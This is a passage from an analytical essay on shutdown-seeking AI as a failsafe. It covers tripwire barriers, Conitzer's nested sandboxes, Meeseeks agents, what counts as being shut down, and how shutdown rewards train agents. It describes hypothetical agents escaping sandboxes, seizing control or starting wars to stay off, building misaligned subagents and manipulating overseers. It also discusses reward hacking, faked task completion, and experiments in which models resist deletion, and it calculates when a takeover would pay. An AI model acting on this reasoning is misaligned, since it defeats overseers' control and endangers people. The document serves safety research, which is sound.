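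Martin and colleagues call their proposal tentative and warn that a suicidal agent "will pose a safety risk in itself". They consider it a significant design challenge to give such an agent a relatively safe way to destroy itself. In their mathematics, death is worth 0 however it happens. Although they don't spell this out, an agent that could end itself either by pressing a switch or by blowing up the building would therefore have no reason, as far as its death is concerned, to prefer the switch. Martin and colleagues also caution that agents people can build may behave differently from AIXI and related agents.

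### Whether the missing probability means death

Hutter has since questioned the interpretation behind these results. He and Wyeth know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor model of the world, in which case the missing predictions are not evidence that the agent is about to die.

They argue that it is equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, the 20% in the earlier example belongs to some continuation, but the agent doesn't know which. It then needs a rule for valuing what it doesn't know, and one rule they examine is to assume the worst. With ordinary rewards, where the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the agent values everything exactly as it would under the death interpretation.

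Wyeth and Hutter's rule makes a large difference when rewards are negative, though they do not apply it to the tripwire. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, which is worth −10 at a discount of 0.9. An agent that earns −0.5 per step expects −5 from carrying on, so it avoids the missing probability and no longer prefers death. This does not refute the 2016 result, because Wyeth and Hutter concede that nothing in their view of the missing probability requires the agent to be so pessimistic, but it does mean that the result depends on a contested reading of AIXI's mathematics.

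A designer could avoid the dispute by writing death into the agent's model as an explicit state worth 0 and keeping every other reward negative. But the agent would then want to die because of a value somebody chose, like the shutdown payoff in MIRI's model. This design would also have the drawback Soares and colleagues identified, since an agent that could not end its own life would have a reason to get people to kill it.

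### What a survivor comes to believe

AIμ is given the true level of danger in its environment, but AIXI has to estimate it from experience. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls towards zero when it cannot die, correctly (Theorem 9), but also when the danger is real (Theorems 10 and 11).

To prove this, Martin and colleagues compare the true environment with a safe copy, in which they scale up the probabilities of the percepts until they add up to 1. In the earlier example, 50% and 30% become 62.5% and 37.5%. Each time the agent survives a risky step, it gives the safe copy more weight, because survival was more likely there. Suppose the true risk of death is 10% per step and AIXI starts out giving the two environments equal weight. After ten steps, the odds of the true environment against the safe copy are 0.9^10, or about 0.35 to 1. After fifty, they are about 0.005 to 1. Only the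 agent's death could be evidence against the safe copy, and the agent can't learn from its own death. By Theorem 11, AIXI becomes certain, in the limit, that it will not die on the course it is taking.

AIXI can still believe that an action might kill it. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. With ordinary rewards, AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that it would survive, and it goes on believing that jumping might be fatal.

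The paper does not apply these theorems to the tripwire, but in one respect they support it. An agent that has never reached its off switch can go on believing that the switch would kill it, even after it has become sure that nothing else will. Its false confidence that nothing else will kill it also makes the switch more attractive. If an agent earns −0.5 per step and faces a 10% risk of death each time, carrying on is worth about −2.4, because it will probably not have to carry on for long. An agent that wrongly thinks it will live forever puts the value at −5.

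An agent that presses its switch and survives may give up on the switch. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that the switch kills 90% of the time and that it does nothing, so the first press has a 45% chance of working. If the agent survives that press, the probability that the switch works at all falls to one in eleven, and the chance that a second press would kill it falls to about 8%. The agent that earned −0.1 for good work would have tried the switch once, since 45% is just above its threshold of 44%, but would not try again, even if the switch in fact works 90% of the time. It would go back to work or look for another way to die that it had not yet seen fail, which might be far more destructive. Nothing it later experienced could restore its confidence in the switch, because the only convincing evidence would be a press that killed it, so this kind of tripwire needs a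 switch that works the first time.

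## The case for shutdown as the first goal, behind barriers

Martin and colleagues give an agent a reason to end its own existence, but they leave open how it could do so safely and what work it would do first. Goldstein and Robinson and Conitzer try to answer both questions by choosing where to put the off switch and what the agent must be able to do to reach it.

### A harmless goal that people do not share

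Most attempts to give AI safe goals look for goals that match human ones. Russell, for example, proposes agents that try to achieve whatever people want but start out unsure what that is. Goldstein and Robinson instead propose "beneficial goal misalignment", which means giving the agent a goal that people do not share but that is easy to describe and reach. Such an agent does not need to gather money or computing power, which removes a common reason for dangerous behaviour. It would normally be useless as well, so they arrange its surroundings to make useful work its best way of reaching the goal.

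A barrier stops the agent from shutting down until it develops a dangerous capability. If the overseers worry that the agent will learn to hack, they put its shutdown button in a safe locked with cryptographic codes and offer to open the safe in return for finished work. An agent that cannot hack has to work for access. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts down instead of using the skill against people. If the worry is internet access, the overseers keep the shutdown protocol on a website. If they want to contain a robot, they lock it in a room whose only door leads to another room with a clearly marked shutdown button.

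Each barrier has to match the capability closely. Most real hacking exploits flaws in software or tricks people out of their passwords, rather than breaking strong codes. An agent could therefore become a very good hacker without being able to open the safe, so the overseers would need a lock that an ordinary hacker could open.

In another example, the overseers give the agent the goal of shutting down and also command it not to, so that it can shut down only if it learns to disobey. This fits the design less well, because an agent whose only final goal is shutdown has no reason of its own to obey the command. Something else in its design would have to make it obey.

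In their 2023 draft, Goldstein and Robinson wanted the agent to be able to shut down if, and only if, it developed a dangerous capability. The published paper requires only the "if" and treats the "only if" as an ideal. Failing the "if" is worse, because a barrier that is too strong leaves a dangerous agent running. When the barrier is too weak, the agent shuts down early and the overseers lose some work. Overseers who are unsure should therefore choose the weaker barrier.

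### Describing and rewarding the goal

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify than human welfare. Designers who wanted an agent to promote human flourishing would first have to say what flourishing is. Shutdown has a much shorter description, and an agent that has shut down no longer acts, so the goal itself is not dangerous. They suggest counting the agent as shut down when its use of computing power falls below a set threshold.

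Designers also have to turn the goal into a reward, which can go wrong even when the goal is clear. Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI that was meant to stack Lego blocks. Its designers rewarded it based on the height of the bottom of the second block, and it learned to flip the block over. In another case, an AI meant to pick up a simulated ball learned to hover its hand in front of the ball so that the people checking thought it had grasped it.

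One proposal for training an agent to seek shutdown is to put a button in its training environment and give it a large reward each time it presses the button. A computer can record a press without anyone judging the agent's performance, which leaves the agent less room to get the reward through tricks. The agent could still come to care about the button itself rather than about shutdown.

The shutdown goal can also stay the same for every job, whereas a safe way to phrase a goal about paperclips may not help designers who want an agent to manage a business or do scientific research. Each user could have their own shutdown command to offer the agent in return for work.

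When Goldstein and Robinson posted their draft on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, one reader objected that an agent which must complete a task to earn its shutdown "still has most of the standard alignment problems". That seems right. The overseers give the agent access to the switch when they are satisfied, so it gains as much from work that merely looks finished as from work that is finished, much like the AI that hovered its hand in front of the ball. The shutdown goal makes it easier to specify the failsafe, but not to specify good work. The same reader thought the real advantage was in limiting the agent's capabilities, since an agent that gained control over its own situation would use that control to shut down.

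### Why success ends the agent's efforts

An agent can reach a harmless goal and then do harm by trying to make sure that it has really reached it. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment, and their example is an agent that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips. They make three assumptions about it:

- It maximises expected utility.
- It gives every possible event some probability above zero.
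- It gets utility only from reaching its goal.

After making a thousand paperclips, this agent still allows for some chance that it has failed, so it makes more. Suppose it makes a million and is 99.999% sure that it has at least a thousand. Nothing else has any value to it, so it will use any amount of resources to become even slightly more certain, and it eventually competes with people for them. A goal of exactly a thousand paperclips would remove the reason to make more, but the agent could still count them over and over. A deadline might work better if the agent is sure what time it is.

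An agent that wants to shut down and succeeds cannot do any of this, because it is no longer running. Goldstein and Robinson add an argument from Descartes, who held that a thinker can be certain of its own existence. If shutting down means ceasing to exist, an agent cannot wrongly believe that it has shut down, whereas it can wrongly believe that it has made a thousand paperclips. They conclude that an agent that wants to shut down should worry less about failure than an agent with another goal. But the argument deals only with doubts about whether the agent has already shut down. A running agent can still doubt whether its next attempt will work.

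Goldstein and Robinson imagine a shutdown-seeking agent that fears its first attempt at shutdown could fail, and that people would then prevent it from ever trying again. It might decide to disempower humanity first and shut down afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people may stop the takeover and keep the agent from shutting down, which makes a reasonable attempt at shutdown more reliable than a takeover.

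The strength of this reply depends on the odds. Suppose that being off is worth 1 to the agent and staying on is worth 0. If it tries the switch now, it has a 95% chance of success and will never get another chance. If it takes over first, the switch will work 99.9% of the time, but a failed takeover leaves it running for good. If q is the chance that a takeover succeeds, the two plans are worth:

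Try the switch now: 0.95

Take over first: 0.999q

The agent tries the switch now unless q is above about 95.1%, so the reply works for an agent that might well lose a struggle with its overseers, but not for one that is almost certain to win. A better switch would help in both cases. If trying the switch now had a 99.9% chance of success, the agent could not improve its chances by taking over first.

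The published paper adds a reviewer's suggestion that people who notice a takeover attempt can let the agent shut down immediately instead of trying to block it. This might end the attempt, but it undermines the original reply, which relies on the agent losing its chance to shut down if a takeover fails. If the overseers always open the switch when they catch the agent, the takeover plan is worth 0.999q + (1 − q). This is at least 0.999 for any q, so the agent would do better to start a takeover than to try the switch quietly.

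### Escape as the trigger

Perhaps the biggest advantage that Goldstein and Robinson see in their design is that it works as a tripwire. Overseers have to keep track of what an agent can do after its release. If the agent can reach its shutdown switch only by developing a dangerous capability, it will shut down when it does so, and its overseers do not have to watch for that capability directly.

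They concede that the design does little about two other failures. A dangerous agent might recognise a safety test and behave well until its release, and an agent that starts out wanting to shut down might later lose that goal, as people sometimes lose their desires.

The design also seems to reward the agent for becoming dangerous, since hacking or escaping would let it reach shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson are not sure that this gives it more reason than other agents to gain such capabilities, which are useful for most goals. A shutdown-seeking agent would at least use them only to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson would also set up the barrier so that doing the work is the easiest way to reach the switch, and reaching it without doing the work takes a large leap in ability. If an agent still shuts down at once, its overseers learn that the barrier was too weak and can build a better one.

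In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson gave another answer, which the published paper leaves out. They suggested the goal "shut down if you can", which they treated as equivalent to "either do not develop the dangerous capability, or shut down". An agent without the capability has already achieved this goal, so it has no reason to develop the capability. But it also seems to have no reason to work. If it already has everything it wants, it gains nothing from access to the switch, so it would need some other goal before it did anything useful.

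### Safety without corrigibility

Goldstein and Robinson consider their design safe because the agent will let people turn it off, even though it may resist losing its shutdown goal. In their view, an agent can be safe without being corrigible.

Overseers who wanted an agent with a different goal could shut this one down and train another. But the ability to change an agent's goal matters most when the goal is wrong. Goldstein and Robinson mention that training might accidentally produce an agent that wants to shut down as many times as possible. That agent would protect its faulty goal too, and would have a reason to resist a shutdown it expected to be its last. Developers can therefore reasonably do without corrigibility only if they are confident they have instilled the right shutdown goal.

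Goldstein and Robinson also compare their design with utility indifference, the balancing method that Soares and colleagues studied. They grant that indifference gives the agent no incentive to manipulate people, though they consider that incentive a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues do. Their main complaint is that indifference would be hard to train because it requires an exact balance between shutdown and the agent's other goals, whereas developers can simply reward an agent for shutting down. This complaint applies less clearly to Thornley's neutral agents, since Cullen and colleagues have had partial success in training them with a fairly simple reward.

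### Conitzer's two sandboxes

Conitzer compares a shutdown goal to a safety valve that opens at a certain pressure, with the agent's capability in place of the pressure. The agent should also shut down "gracefully and quickly", without influencing the world much. Developers can include this in its objective, but objectives are hard to state precisely, so Conitzer also designs the agent's surroundings to encourage it.

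The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed-off environments that limit what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak. It should be just strong enough that people would start to worry if the agent got out, because a stronger one would keep an agent that is capable enough to be worrying from reaching its shutdown switch.

The off switch is just outside the inner sandbox, and Conitzer wants it to be extremely simple, fast and reliable. An agent that has just escaped should not need a long plan to shut down, or time to carry one out. A reliable switch also gives the agent less reason to hedge, as in the takeover example.

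The outer sandbox surrounds both the inner sandbox and the switch, and should be as hard and as slow to break out of as possible. It keeps an agent that has left the inner sandbox close to the switch and away from other computing resources. The developers also tell the agent that the preferred way to shut down is to leave the inner sandbox and press the switch, not to break out of the outer sandbox.

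To be useful, the agent still needs some way to communicate with people, perhaps only by text message. This limits how secure the outer sandbox can be, because the agent could use its messages to persuade someone to change the computer system it runs on. One alternative would be to keep the sandbox sealed until the agent is off and only then read its work. Conitzer points out that the work itself could be a trick to get people to reactivate the agent outside the sandbox. The agent might try this if it thought someone could be looking before it was off.

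The inner sandbox needs several exits because an agent can become dangerous in several ways. If the developers are worried about unrestricted web access, they can set up a public website, tell the agent about it, and arrange for a single visit to release the agent from the inner sandbox or shut it down directly. This exit is quicker than the one in Goldstein and Robinson's version, where the agent has to find the shutdown protocol online and then use it. The website might also detect an agent that can manipulate people, since such an agent could probably persuade someone to visit it.

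Conitzer also suggests puzzles that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. Solving them would open the inner sandbox. They would have to be easier than manipulating the people the agent talks to, because the inner sandbox would be too strong if an agent could manipulate people but could not get out. Conitzer admits that developers may not get all these judgements right. The puzzles should also be ones the agent solves immediately or never. Otherwise, an agent might spend years on a puzzle, then solve it and shut itself down after people had come to depend on it.

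### Acting before people have to decide

Conitzer notes that an agent that merely lets people turn it off is a good safeguard only if they can tell when it should be off and then act on that judgement. They may find the agent hard to assess, and may be tempted to keep it running because it is so useful. An agent that aims to stay on might also be able to prevent its shutdown by the time anyone recognises the danger. If the agent's goal is shutdown, it can turn itself off without waiting for anyone to notice.

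The design still depends on human judgement, since people have to choose which capabilities open the inner sandbox. But they can choose before they rely on the agent and before it can argue with them.

Conitzer presents the shutdown goal as an addition to other safety methods. Developers can use whatever methods they have to make the agent pursue its secondary goal safely, and add shutdown as a failsafe in case those methods fail. Some existing research would also help the failsafe. For example, an agent trained to change its surroundings as little as possible would be more likely to press the switch and do nothing else.

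Conitzer explains why nobody can prove in general that adding the shutdown goal never makes things worse. Developers might accidentally release an AI that was more powerful than they intended but happened to be good for people, and the failsafe would shut it down. A proof must therefore assume that people want to shut down any AI whose capabilities make them uncomfortable, even though they may lose something good. Conitzer also sketches an informal proof that the whole design would prevent dangerous AI. This proof needs strong assumptions, and Conitzer warns developers not to treat the design as permission to rush ahead.

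### Meeseeks agents

Zhang (2023) proposed a similar design in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, posted on LessWrong in May 2023, twelve days before Goldstein posted the draft there. A commenter on the draft suggested calling Goldstein and Robinson's idea the Meeseeks approach too. The name comes from the animated series *Rick and Morty*, in which a Meeseeks is a creature that exists to complete one task, finds existence painful, and vanishes once it has finished.

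Zhang's agent has shutdown as its main goal and its assigned task as its second, a ranking Conitzer later used. People normally turn the agent off, but it can also turn itself off by solving a "tripwire problem". Zhang suggests setting several to detect different capabilities. A hard general problem would limit how capable the agent could become before it shut down. Solving an easy problem slightly outside its assigned subject would show that its thinking had spread beyond that subject. Another problem could be visible only to an agent with situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and its circumstances.

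The hidden problem partly answers the worry about rewarding dangerous capabilities. An agent that lacks situational awareness cannot see the problem, so it has no reason from the problem to become aware. Zhang thought this would be harder to arrange for problems outside the agent's subject. There might also be no problem of the right difficulty, if every problem is either easy enough for any useful agent to solve or too hard for any agent that people can still control.

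One commenter on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* argued that offering an agent shutdown in return for work is really a threat to keep it running if it refuses. Since it would prefer never to have existed, a clever agent might refuse to work, reasoning that people would not build agents they expected to refuse. Zhang replied that the agent would still want to do its task, though less than it wanted to shut down, and that an agent capable of such reasoning ought to set off the tripwire. Conitzer could also give this reply, but Goldstein and Robinson could not, because their agent does not value the work and does it only in exchange for shutdown.

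The commenter still objected that developers with enough control to instil such a precise set of goals could instead give the agent a safe version of the task. Zhang replied that shutting down immediately may be an unusually easy goal to instil. They disagreed about what training can achieve, and neither had any experiments to settle it.

The same commenter proposed dropping the task and using the agents as a fire alarm. Developers would train a series of increasingly capable systems that wanted only to shut themselves down. When one succeeded, they would know that more capable systems were too dangerous to build until someone could align them. The commenter doubted that even this would work, but Zhang thought it was better than the original idea because it needed fewer assumptions. This version also avoids the problem of threats, since nobody asks the agent to do anything.

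Another commenter objected on moral grounds that making a mind that wishes not to exist might be as bad as making someone in constant, extreme suffering. Zhang added this to the post's list of problems, but suspected that much of the intuition came from comparing the agent with suicidal people. The barriers make the objection more serious because they frustrate the agent's main desire for as long as it remains useful. Neither Goldstein and Robinson nor Conitzer discusses the objection.

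The idea returned in Slime Mold Time Mold's blog post *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026). The post draws on a list of AI systems that exploited loopholes in their goals, including one that killed itself at the end of the first level of the game Road Runner to avoid losing in the second. This example only weakly supports the idea, because dying was the agent's way of doing better in the game rather than its goal.

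Slime Mold Time Mold proposes that completing the task should be easiest for the agent, shutting itself down harder, and killing people hardest. In *Rick and Morty*, this order of difficulty breaks down when Jerry sets a task so difficult that the Meeseeks find it easier to try to kill him. With a real agent, the order would have to hold for every task, even as the agent became more capable. A reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft doubted that it would hold for the most valuable tasks, such as automating alignment research, because failing catastrophically would be a far easier way to get people to shut the agent down.

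## What counts as being shut down

All of these designs assume that an agent that reaches its switch will end up off in the sense its overseers care about. Goldstein and Robinson think "off" is easy to define. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, an article from an online collection on AI alignment, warns that defining it probably seems "deceptively trivial". It asks what would stop an agent from building a second system that takes over all the matter in the universe to make sure nothing ever reactivates the agent.

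### Five definitions

An agent built on a language model has several parts that can stop separately, so "shut down" can mean more than one thing. Its weights are the file of numbers that training produced. A process is one running program that uses the weights, and many processes can use copies of the same file at once. The agent may also keep a written memory, and a surrounding program usually passes it instructions and carries out its choices.

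Overseers could define "off" by any of these parts, by the agent's use of computing power, or by the button. The table gives two ways each definition can fail.

| Definition of "shut down" | Met while the system still acts | Met destructively |
|---|---|---|
| Computing use falls below a threshold | The agent moves its work to machines that the meter does not cover | It cuts the power to a whole data centre |
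| The button goes down | It disconnects the button and then presses it | It does damage until its overseers press the button |
| The running process ends | A new process starts from the same weights and memory | It wrecks the computer, along with everything else that runs there |
| The agent writes no new memories | It goes on acting on its old ones | It wipes storage that it shares with other people |
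| No copy of the weights remains | A retrained version with slightly different weights carries on | It breaks into every computer that might hold a copy |

The problems in the middle column also affect ordinary off switches, since overseers who end one process may miss another. Those in the last column arise because the agent is trying to satisfy the definition, and its attempts can also worsen the problems in the middle column. For example, an agent with a secondary goal, as in Conitzer's design, would do best by finding a way to count as off while continuing its task.

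Conitzer compares different wordings of the goal. An agent that wanted only to press the button, and stayed on afterwards, might gather resources to check that it had really pressed it, or press it again and again. An agent that wanted to be shut down may choose another method, such as blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to press the button and thereby shut down. This rules out both pressing a disconnected button and bypassing the button, but the agent still needs to know what "shut down" means.

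### Work that cannot stop at once

Soares and colleagues find shutdown easy to picture for an agent that runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world. It saves its state to disk and turns off the power. Shutdown is harder to picture for an agent that has started constructing a building. If it stops controlling its heavy machinery as soon as it receives the shutdown signal, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. And if the rules let it stay on to dispose of dangerous materials, it may follow them in a way nobody intended.

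Ordinary off switches share this problem. Cutting the power to a self-driving car on a motorway is unsafe. Arbital's *Shutdown problem* therefore describes the target as suspending safely to disk and possibly aborting plans in progress. *Shutdown utility function* goes further and describes a goal of safely aborting all previous plans and actions, with little effect on the world, as preferable.

The problem is harder for a shutdown-seeking agent because it decides when to stop. Conitzer's two aims, a graceful shutdown and a quick one, conflict on a building site, where an agent operating a crane should lower the load before it stops. An agent that wants only to be off has no reason of its own to do this. If its designers tell it to make everything safe first, it has to judge when everything is safe, and an agent that also wants to finish its task may be slow to decide that it is.

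### Which machine is "itself"

In 2023, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, criticized the definition in the comments on Goldstein and Robinson's draft, objecting that proposals of this kind assume a single agent on a single computer. Gwern gave the counterexample of AutoGPT, a program that calls a language model repeatedly to plan and carry out a task. Each call ends by itself once the model has produced its next piece of text, so ending a call achieves nothing. The surrounding program can keep running when the model isn't. If the model runs on another company's servers, it is unclear what the agent could turn off.

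Developers also compress models, average them together and fine-tune them (train them further on new examples). An agent that writes machine-learning code may train a new model. Gwern asked which of the resulting models would still be the agent "itself".

Goldstein replied that an agent with at least human-level general intelligence would need some idea of what counts as itself, and that developers could perhaps use that idea to define shutdown. Goldstein agreed that the language models of the time probably had no such idea. For agents that record their experiences in a written memory, Goldstein proposed a simpler test, counting an agent as off once it stops adding to the record. Gwern answered that an agent with a frozen memory could still write a script that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and copies the agent onto them, and that it could also keep an identical record in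 the computer's working memory.

Gwern's deeper objection was that there may be no fact about what counts as the agent "itself". Under strict mathematical identity, models that compute different functions are different models, so an agent that wanted only its own shutdown would not care if a lightly retrained version of it ran forever. Any looser definition has to be practical, counting a model as part of the agent if leaving it running would be bad for people. But an agent that could apply this test accurately would already know what is bad for people. In Gwern's view, developers who could build such an agent would have solved a much harder problem and would not need the shutdown goal.

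This is convincing if the definition has to cover everything an agent might build or become, but overseers may be able to use a narrower one. If an agent in Conitzer's design leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch before doing anything else, overseers can specify what must stop by listing the processes in the sandbox, much as in the single-computer case that Soares and colleagues find easy. That list is no longer enough once the agent has done work outside the sandbox, as many coding agents already do.

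Goldstein later returned to the question with two legal scholars. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) asks how the law could tell one AI agent from another, and treats an agent as any collection of systems that acts on a coherent set of goals. By that definition, ending one conversation is a shutdown that the agent has reason to avoid if each conversation has its own goals, but not if all the running copies of the model share their goals. The paper describes a model that starts seventeen copies of itself for one job, and an agent whose weights, instructions and context change gradually until none of the original remains. It calls the problem of identifying agents unsolved. That concedes much of Gwern's premise, although an agent might know its own boundaries better than a court could.

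Recent experiments suggest that training can easily change what a model counts as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained separate versions of five models to identify with their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short dialogues that described what the model is and when it ends, but expressed no wishes. Before training, the models called an identical copy "me" in fewer than 1% of answers. Afterwards, this rose to 70% for the weights version, 80% for the goal version and 83% for the preferences version, but was zero for the running-process version.

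The models' choices changed as well. The weights version refused to let a maintainer delete its weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models. But it approved its own shutdown and deletion 74% of the time when an identical copy was going to take over its work, compared with 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model.

These results partly support Goldstein, since a model can acquire an idea of itself and make choices that fit it. But a small amount of training produced five different ideas of itself, so a capable agent's idea of itself may not be the one its overseers intended. The evidence is also limited to multiple-choice answers from models without a shutdown goal.

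Schlatter and colleagues also found in their shutdown experiments that models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told in the prompt that the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues infer from this that some models care about their copies. But the models were also told in the prompt that they would never run again, so the effect may have come from the emphasis on survival.

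Some ideas of the self would make shutdown too easy. Hao and Ho's goal version learned that replacing its objective would produce a different individual. A shutdown-seeking agent that thought this way could end "itself" by changing its own goal, and the same machine would keep running with the new one. A commenter on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* suggested the same loophole. Goldstein and Robinson mention similar cases, such as an agent that believes it dies when it splits into two, or whenever it changes.

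### Successors and subagents

Even a clear boundary would not cover separate systems the agent builds. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their design shares this problem with utility indifference. If overseers promise an agent shutdown in return for making enough paperclips, it may build subagents that specialise in parts of production. These subagents could be dangerous if shutting down is not one of their own goals.

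Goldstein and Robinson reply that the agent would worry, as people who design AI do, that a subagent might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an undesirable way. Since a shutdown goal works for any task, the agent might well give its subagents that goal too. In the comments, Goldstein made the same argument about successors.

Gwern asked why the agent would care what goals other systems have, since its own goal concerns only its own shutdown. It might even build agents without that goal to help get itself shut down. Gwern added that selection would favour such agents even if nobody intended it. If one successor in a hundred lacked the shutdown goal, it would still be running after the other ninety-nine had turned themselves off. Users would also try to remove a safety mechanism that annoyed them.

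Another reader described how this could happen. The overseers ask the agent for a program that helps with alignment research, and offer the agent the switch in return. The agent does not need to give the program good goals, because it only has to keep the program confined until the overseers have checked it and let the agent shut down. After that, the program can start trying to escape.

This is a serious problem for Goldstein's reply. People worry about a misaligned successor largely because they, or others they care about, will have to live with it. A shutdown-seeking agent needs its subagents to behave only until it is shut down. It has a reason to stop them from interfering with its shutdown, and perhaps from restarting it, but no reason to care about any other harm they do later.

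Hao and Ho also asked their models to configure a more capable successor. In 96% of answers, the untrained models chose a successor that follows its operator. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers. An agent that identified in one of these ways might pass on its shutdown goal, as Goldstein expects, but it would do so because it counts the successor as itself. It would then not be fully shut down until the successor was shut down too.

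### Staying off

Goldstein and Robinson distinguish between wanting to be shut down temporarily and wanting to be shut down permanently. An agent that wants a temporary shutdown may first set up cyber defences so that people cannot permanently disable it while it is off. It has more reason to do this if it also has a secondary goal, such as making paperclips, that it could pursue once it is back on. They think an agent that wants a permanent shutdown may have less reason to set up such defences.

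Several readers of the draft thought permanent shutdown was the more dangerous goal, because people might turn the agent back on. One suggested that the agent might start a nuclear war so that nobody was left to restart, repair or power it. A commenter on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* imagined the agent building a successor that would kill everyone and then shut itself down.

A more reliable switch does not solve this problem. Suppose the agent values permanent shutdown at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If the switch always works but there is a 20% chance that someone will later restart the agent, pressing it has an expected value of 0.8. Suppose also that a successful takeover would let the agent make sure it stays off, while a failed one would leave it running. The agent then prefers to attempt a takeover whenever the chance of success is above 80%.

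The agent would have good reason to expect a restart. Zhang reassures overseers that they can always turn the agent back on if they think it shut down by mistake, but advises them to think hard first. Arbel and colleagues note that the AI company Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because some models try to avoid shutdown. An agent that wants to be off for good would see the stored weights as a threat, though the commitment might reassure a model that wants to survive.

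Ordinary off switches do not create this fear, since an agent with a task to finish would usually want to be restarted. One reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft concluded that the agent must want to be off now without caring whether anyone turns it on later. An agent that wanted to be turned off as often as possible might seize control of the switch and turn itself off and on forever, while one that wanted to be turned off only once might turn itself back on afterwards and do whatever it liked.

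### Copies and similar agents

The fear of being restarted becomes more dangerous if the agent thinks of itself as more than a single copy. An anonymous reviewer of Goldstein and Robinson's paper raised the case of an agent that believes it is identical with all its copies, or with all similar versions. Such an agent might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that none of them ever ran again. It might also object to its overseers' plan to learn from each early shutdown and try again with a new version, because it could regard the new version as itself.

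Developers could instead try to give the agent a narrow idea of itself. Hao and Ho's running-process version learned that it ends when its process ends, even if someone preserves or replays its context. A shutdown-seeking agent with this view would have no reason to fear a restart, because it would see whatever started up later as a different individual. It also would not mind if its copies kept running, so it would have no reason to hunt them down. That might be acceptable if each copy wanted its own shutdown and had its own way to reach a switch. But this approach would not help with the variants Gwern worried about, which had lost the goal.

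Conitzer points out that even an agent that cares only about its own shutdown might decide to help others shut down. Whether it does depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose between actions. An agent using causal decision theory considers only what its action would cause. An agent using evidential decision theory also considers what its action is evidence of, including what similar agents are likely to do.

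For example, suppose two similar agents are in different laboratories. Each has a 90% chance of shutting down unaided and a 98% chance with the other's help, but giving help lowers the helper's own chance by 2 percentage points. Not helping therefore leaves each agent with a higher chance of shutdown whatever the other does, so a causal agent refuses. An evidential agent may expect the other to make the same choice 95% of the time. Its own chance of shutdown is then 95.6% if it helps and 90.4% if it does not, so it helps. Conitzer thinks that functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would follow if its way of reasoning produced a given choice wherever it occurs, may also recommend helping.

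An agent that delayed its own shutdown to help other agents shut down would no longer be shutting down quickly and with little effect on the world, and the other laboratory might want its agent to stay on. Conitzer does not expect such behaviour from today's AI, but doubts that people can predict how a more capable system would think. The concern also applies to ordinary agents, since the same reasoning could lead those that want to stay on to help one another.

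Conitzer's tentative remedy is to make the goal "to shut yourself down without outside help from other AIs". The agent would then gain nothing by helping other AIs, because any help it received in return would not count. But the new wording could cause trouble for overseers who use one AI system to monitor another. If the monitor turned the agent off, the agent would not have achieved its goal, so it would have a reason to avoid this.

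## What an agent trained on a shutdown reward would learn

However carefully developers word a shutdown goal, they still have to train an agent to have it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving the agent a large reward each time a shutdown button is pressed. This reinforces whatever behaviour led to the press, but it does not determine what the agent comes to want, and so does not determine what it will do if the button looks or works differently.

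### Why the reward teaches haste

Suppose a press earns a reward R, and training multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. A press after t steps is then worth:

γ^t × R

If the shutdown reward R is 100 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, pressing the button immediately is worth 100, pressing it after ten steps is worth about 35, and pressing it after fifty is worth about 0.5. Training therefore reinforces early presses much more strongly than late ones.

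Developers could instead charge the agent a penalty c for every step before it turns off. The discounted total of these penalties is:

−c × (1 − γ^t) / (1 − γ)

With c at 10 and γ at 0.9, this equals 100 × 0.9^t − 100, which is the value of the 100-point reward minus a constant. The constant does not affect when the agent should press, so the two schemes create exactly the same hurry. They differ in what satisfies them. The reward comes only from pressing the button, while the penalties stop however the episode ends. (An episode is one run through the training environment.)

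Discounting the reward gives the agent a reason to press the button today rather than next year. This is useful because Conitzer wants an agent that gets out of its sandbox to shut down quickly. But the discount can also lead the agent to rush the work that overseers demand in exchange for access to the button. Suppose a press earns 100, a careful job takes 20 steps and has a 99% chance of satisfying the overseers, and a rushed job takes 10 steps and has a 60% chance. If the overseers reject the job, the episode ends without a reward. At a discount of 0.9 per step, the careful job is worth about 12 and the rushed one about 21, so training favours the rushed job. At 0.99, the careful job is worth about 81 and the rushed one about 54.

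Developers could penalize delay only once the button is within reach. The agent would then shut down promptly without rushing its work, but it would have no reason to finish the work by any particular time.

### Five goals that fit the same training record

In the simplest version of this training, the agent finds a working button, presses it, turns off and earns the reward. Agents with quite different goals would all do this. Suppose that after training, the overseers replace the button with a web page that shuts the agent down when the agent opens it.

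| Goal the agent learned | What it does about the web page |
|---|---|
| Being off | Opens the page once it understands what the page does |
| Pressing the button | Ignores the page and looks for a button, or makes one |
| Collecting the reward | Opens the page only if it expects a reward for doing so |
| Being shut down as often as possible | Arranges for something to restart it, then opens the page |
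| Pressing the button in the training environment | Ignores the page and does whatever else it has learned to do |

Only the first agent has the goal that the failsafe requires. The others are cases of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that leads to the intended behavior in training but not in other situations. Goldstein and Robinson accept that their proposal still faces this problem.

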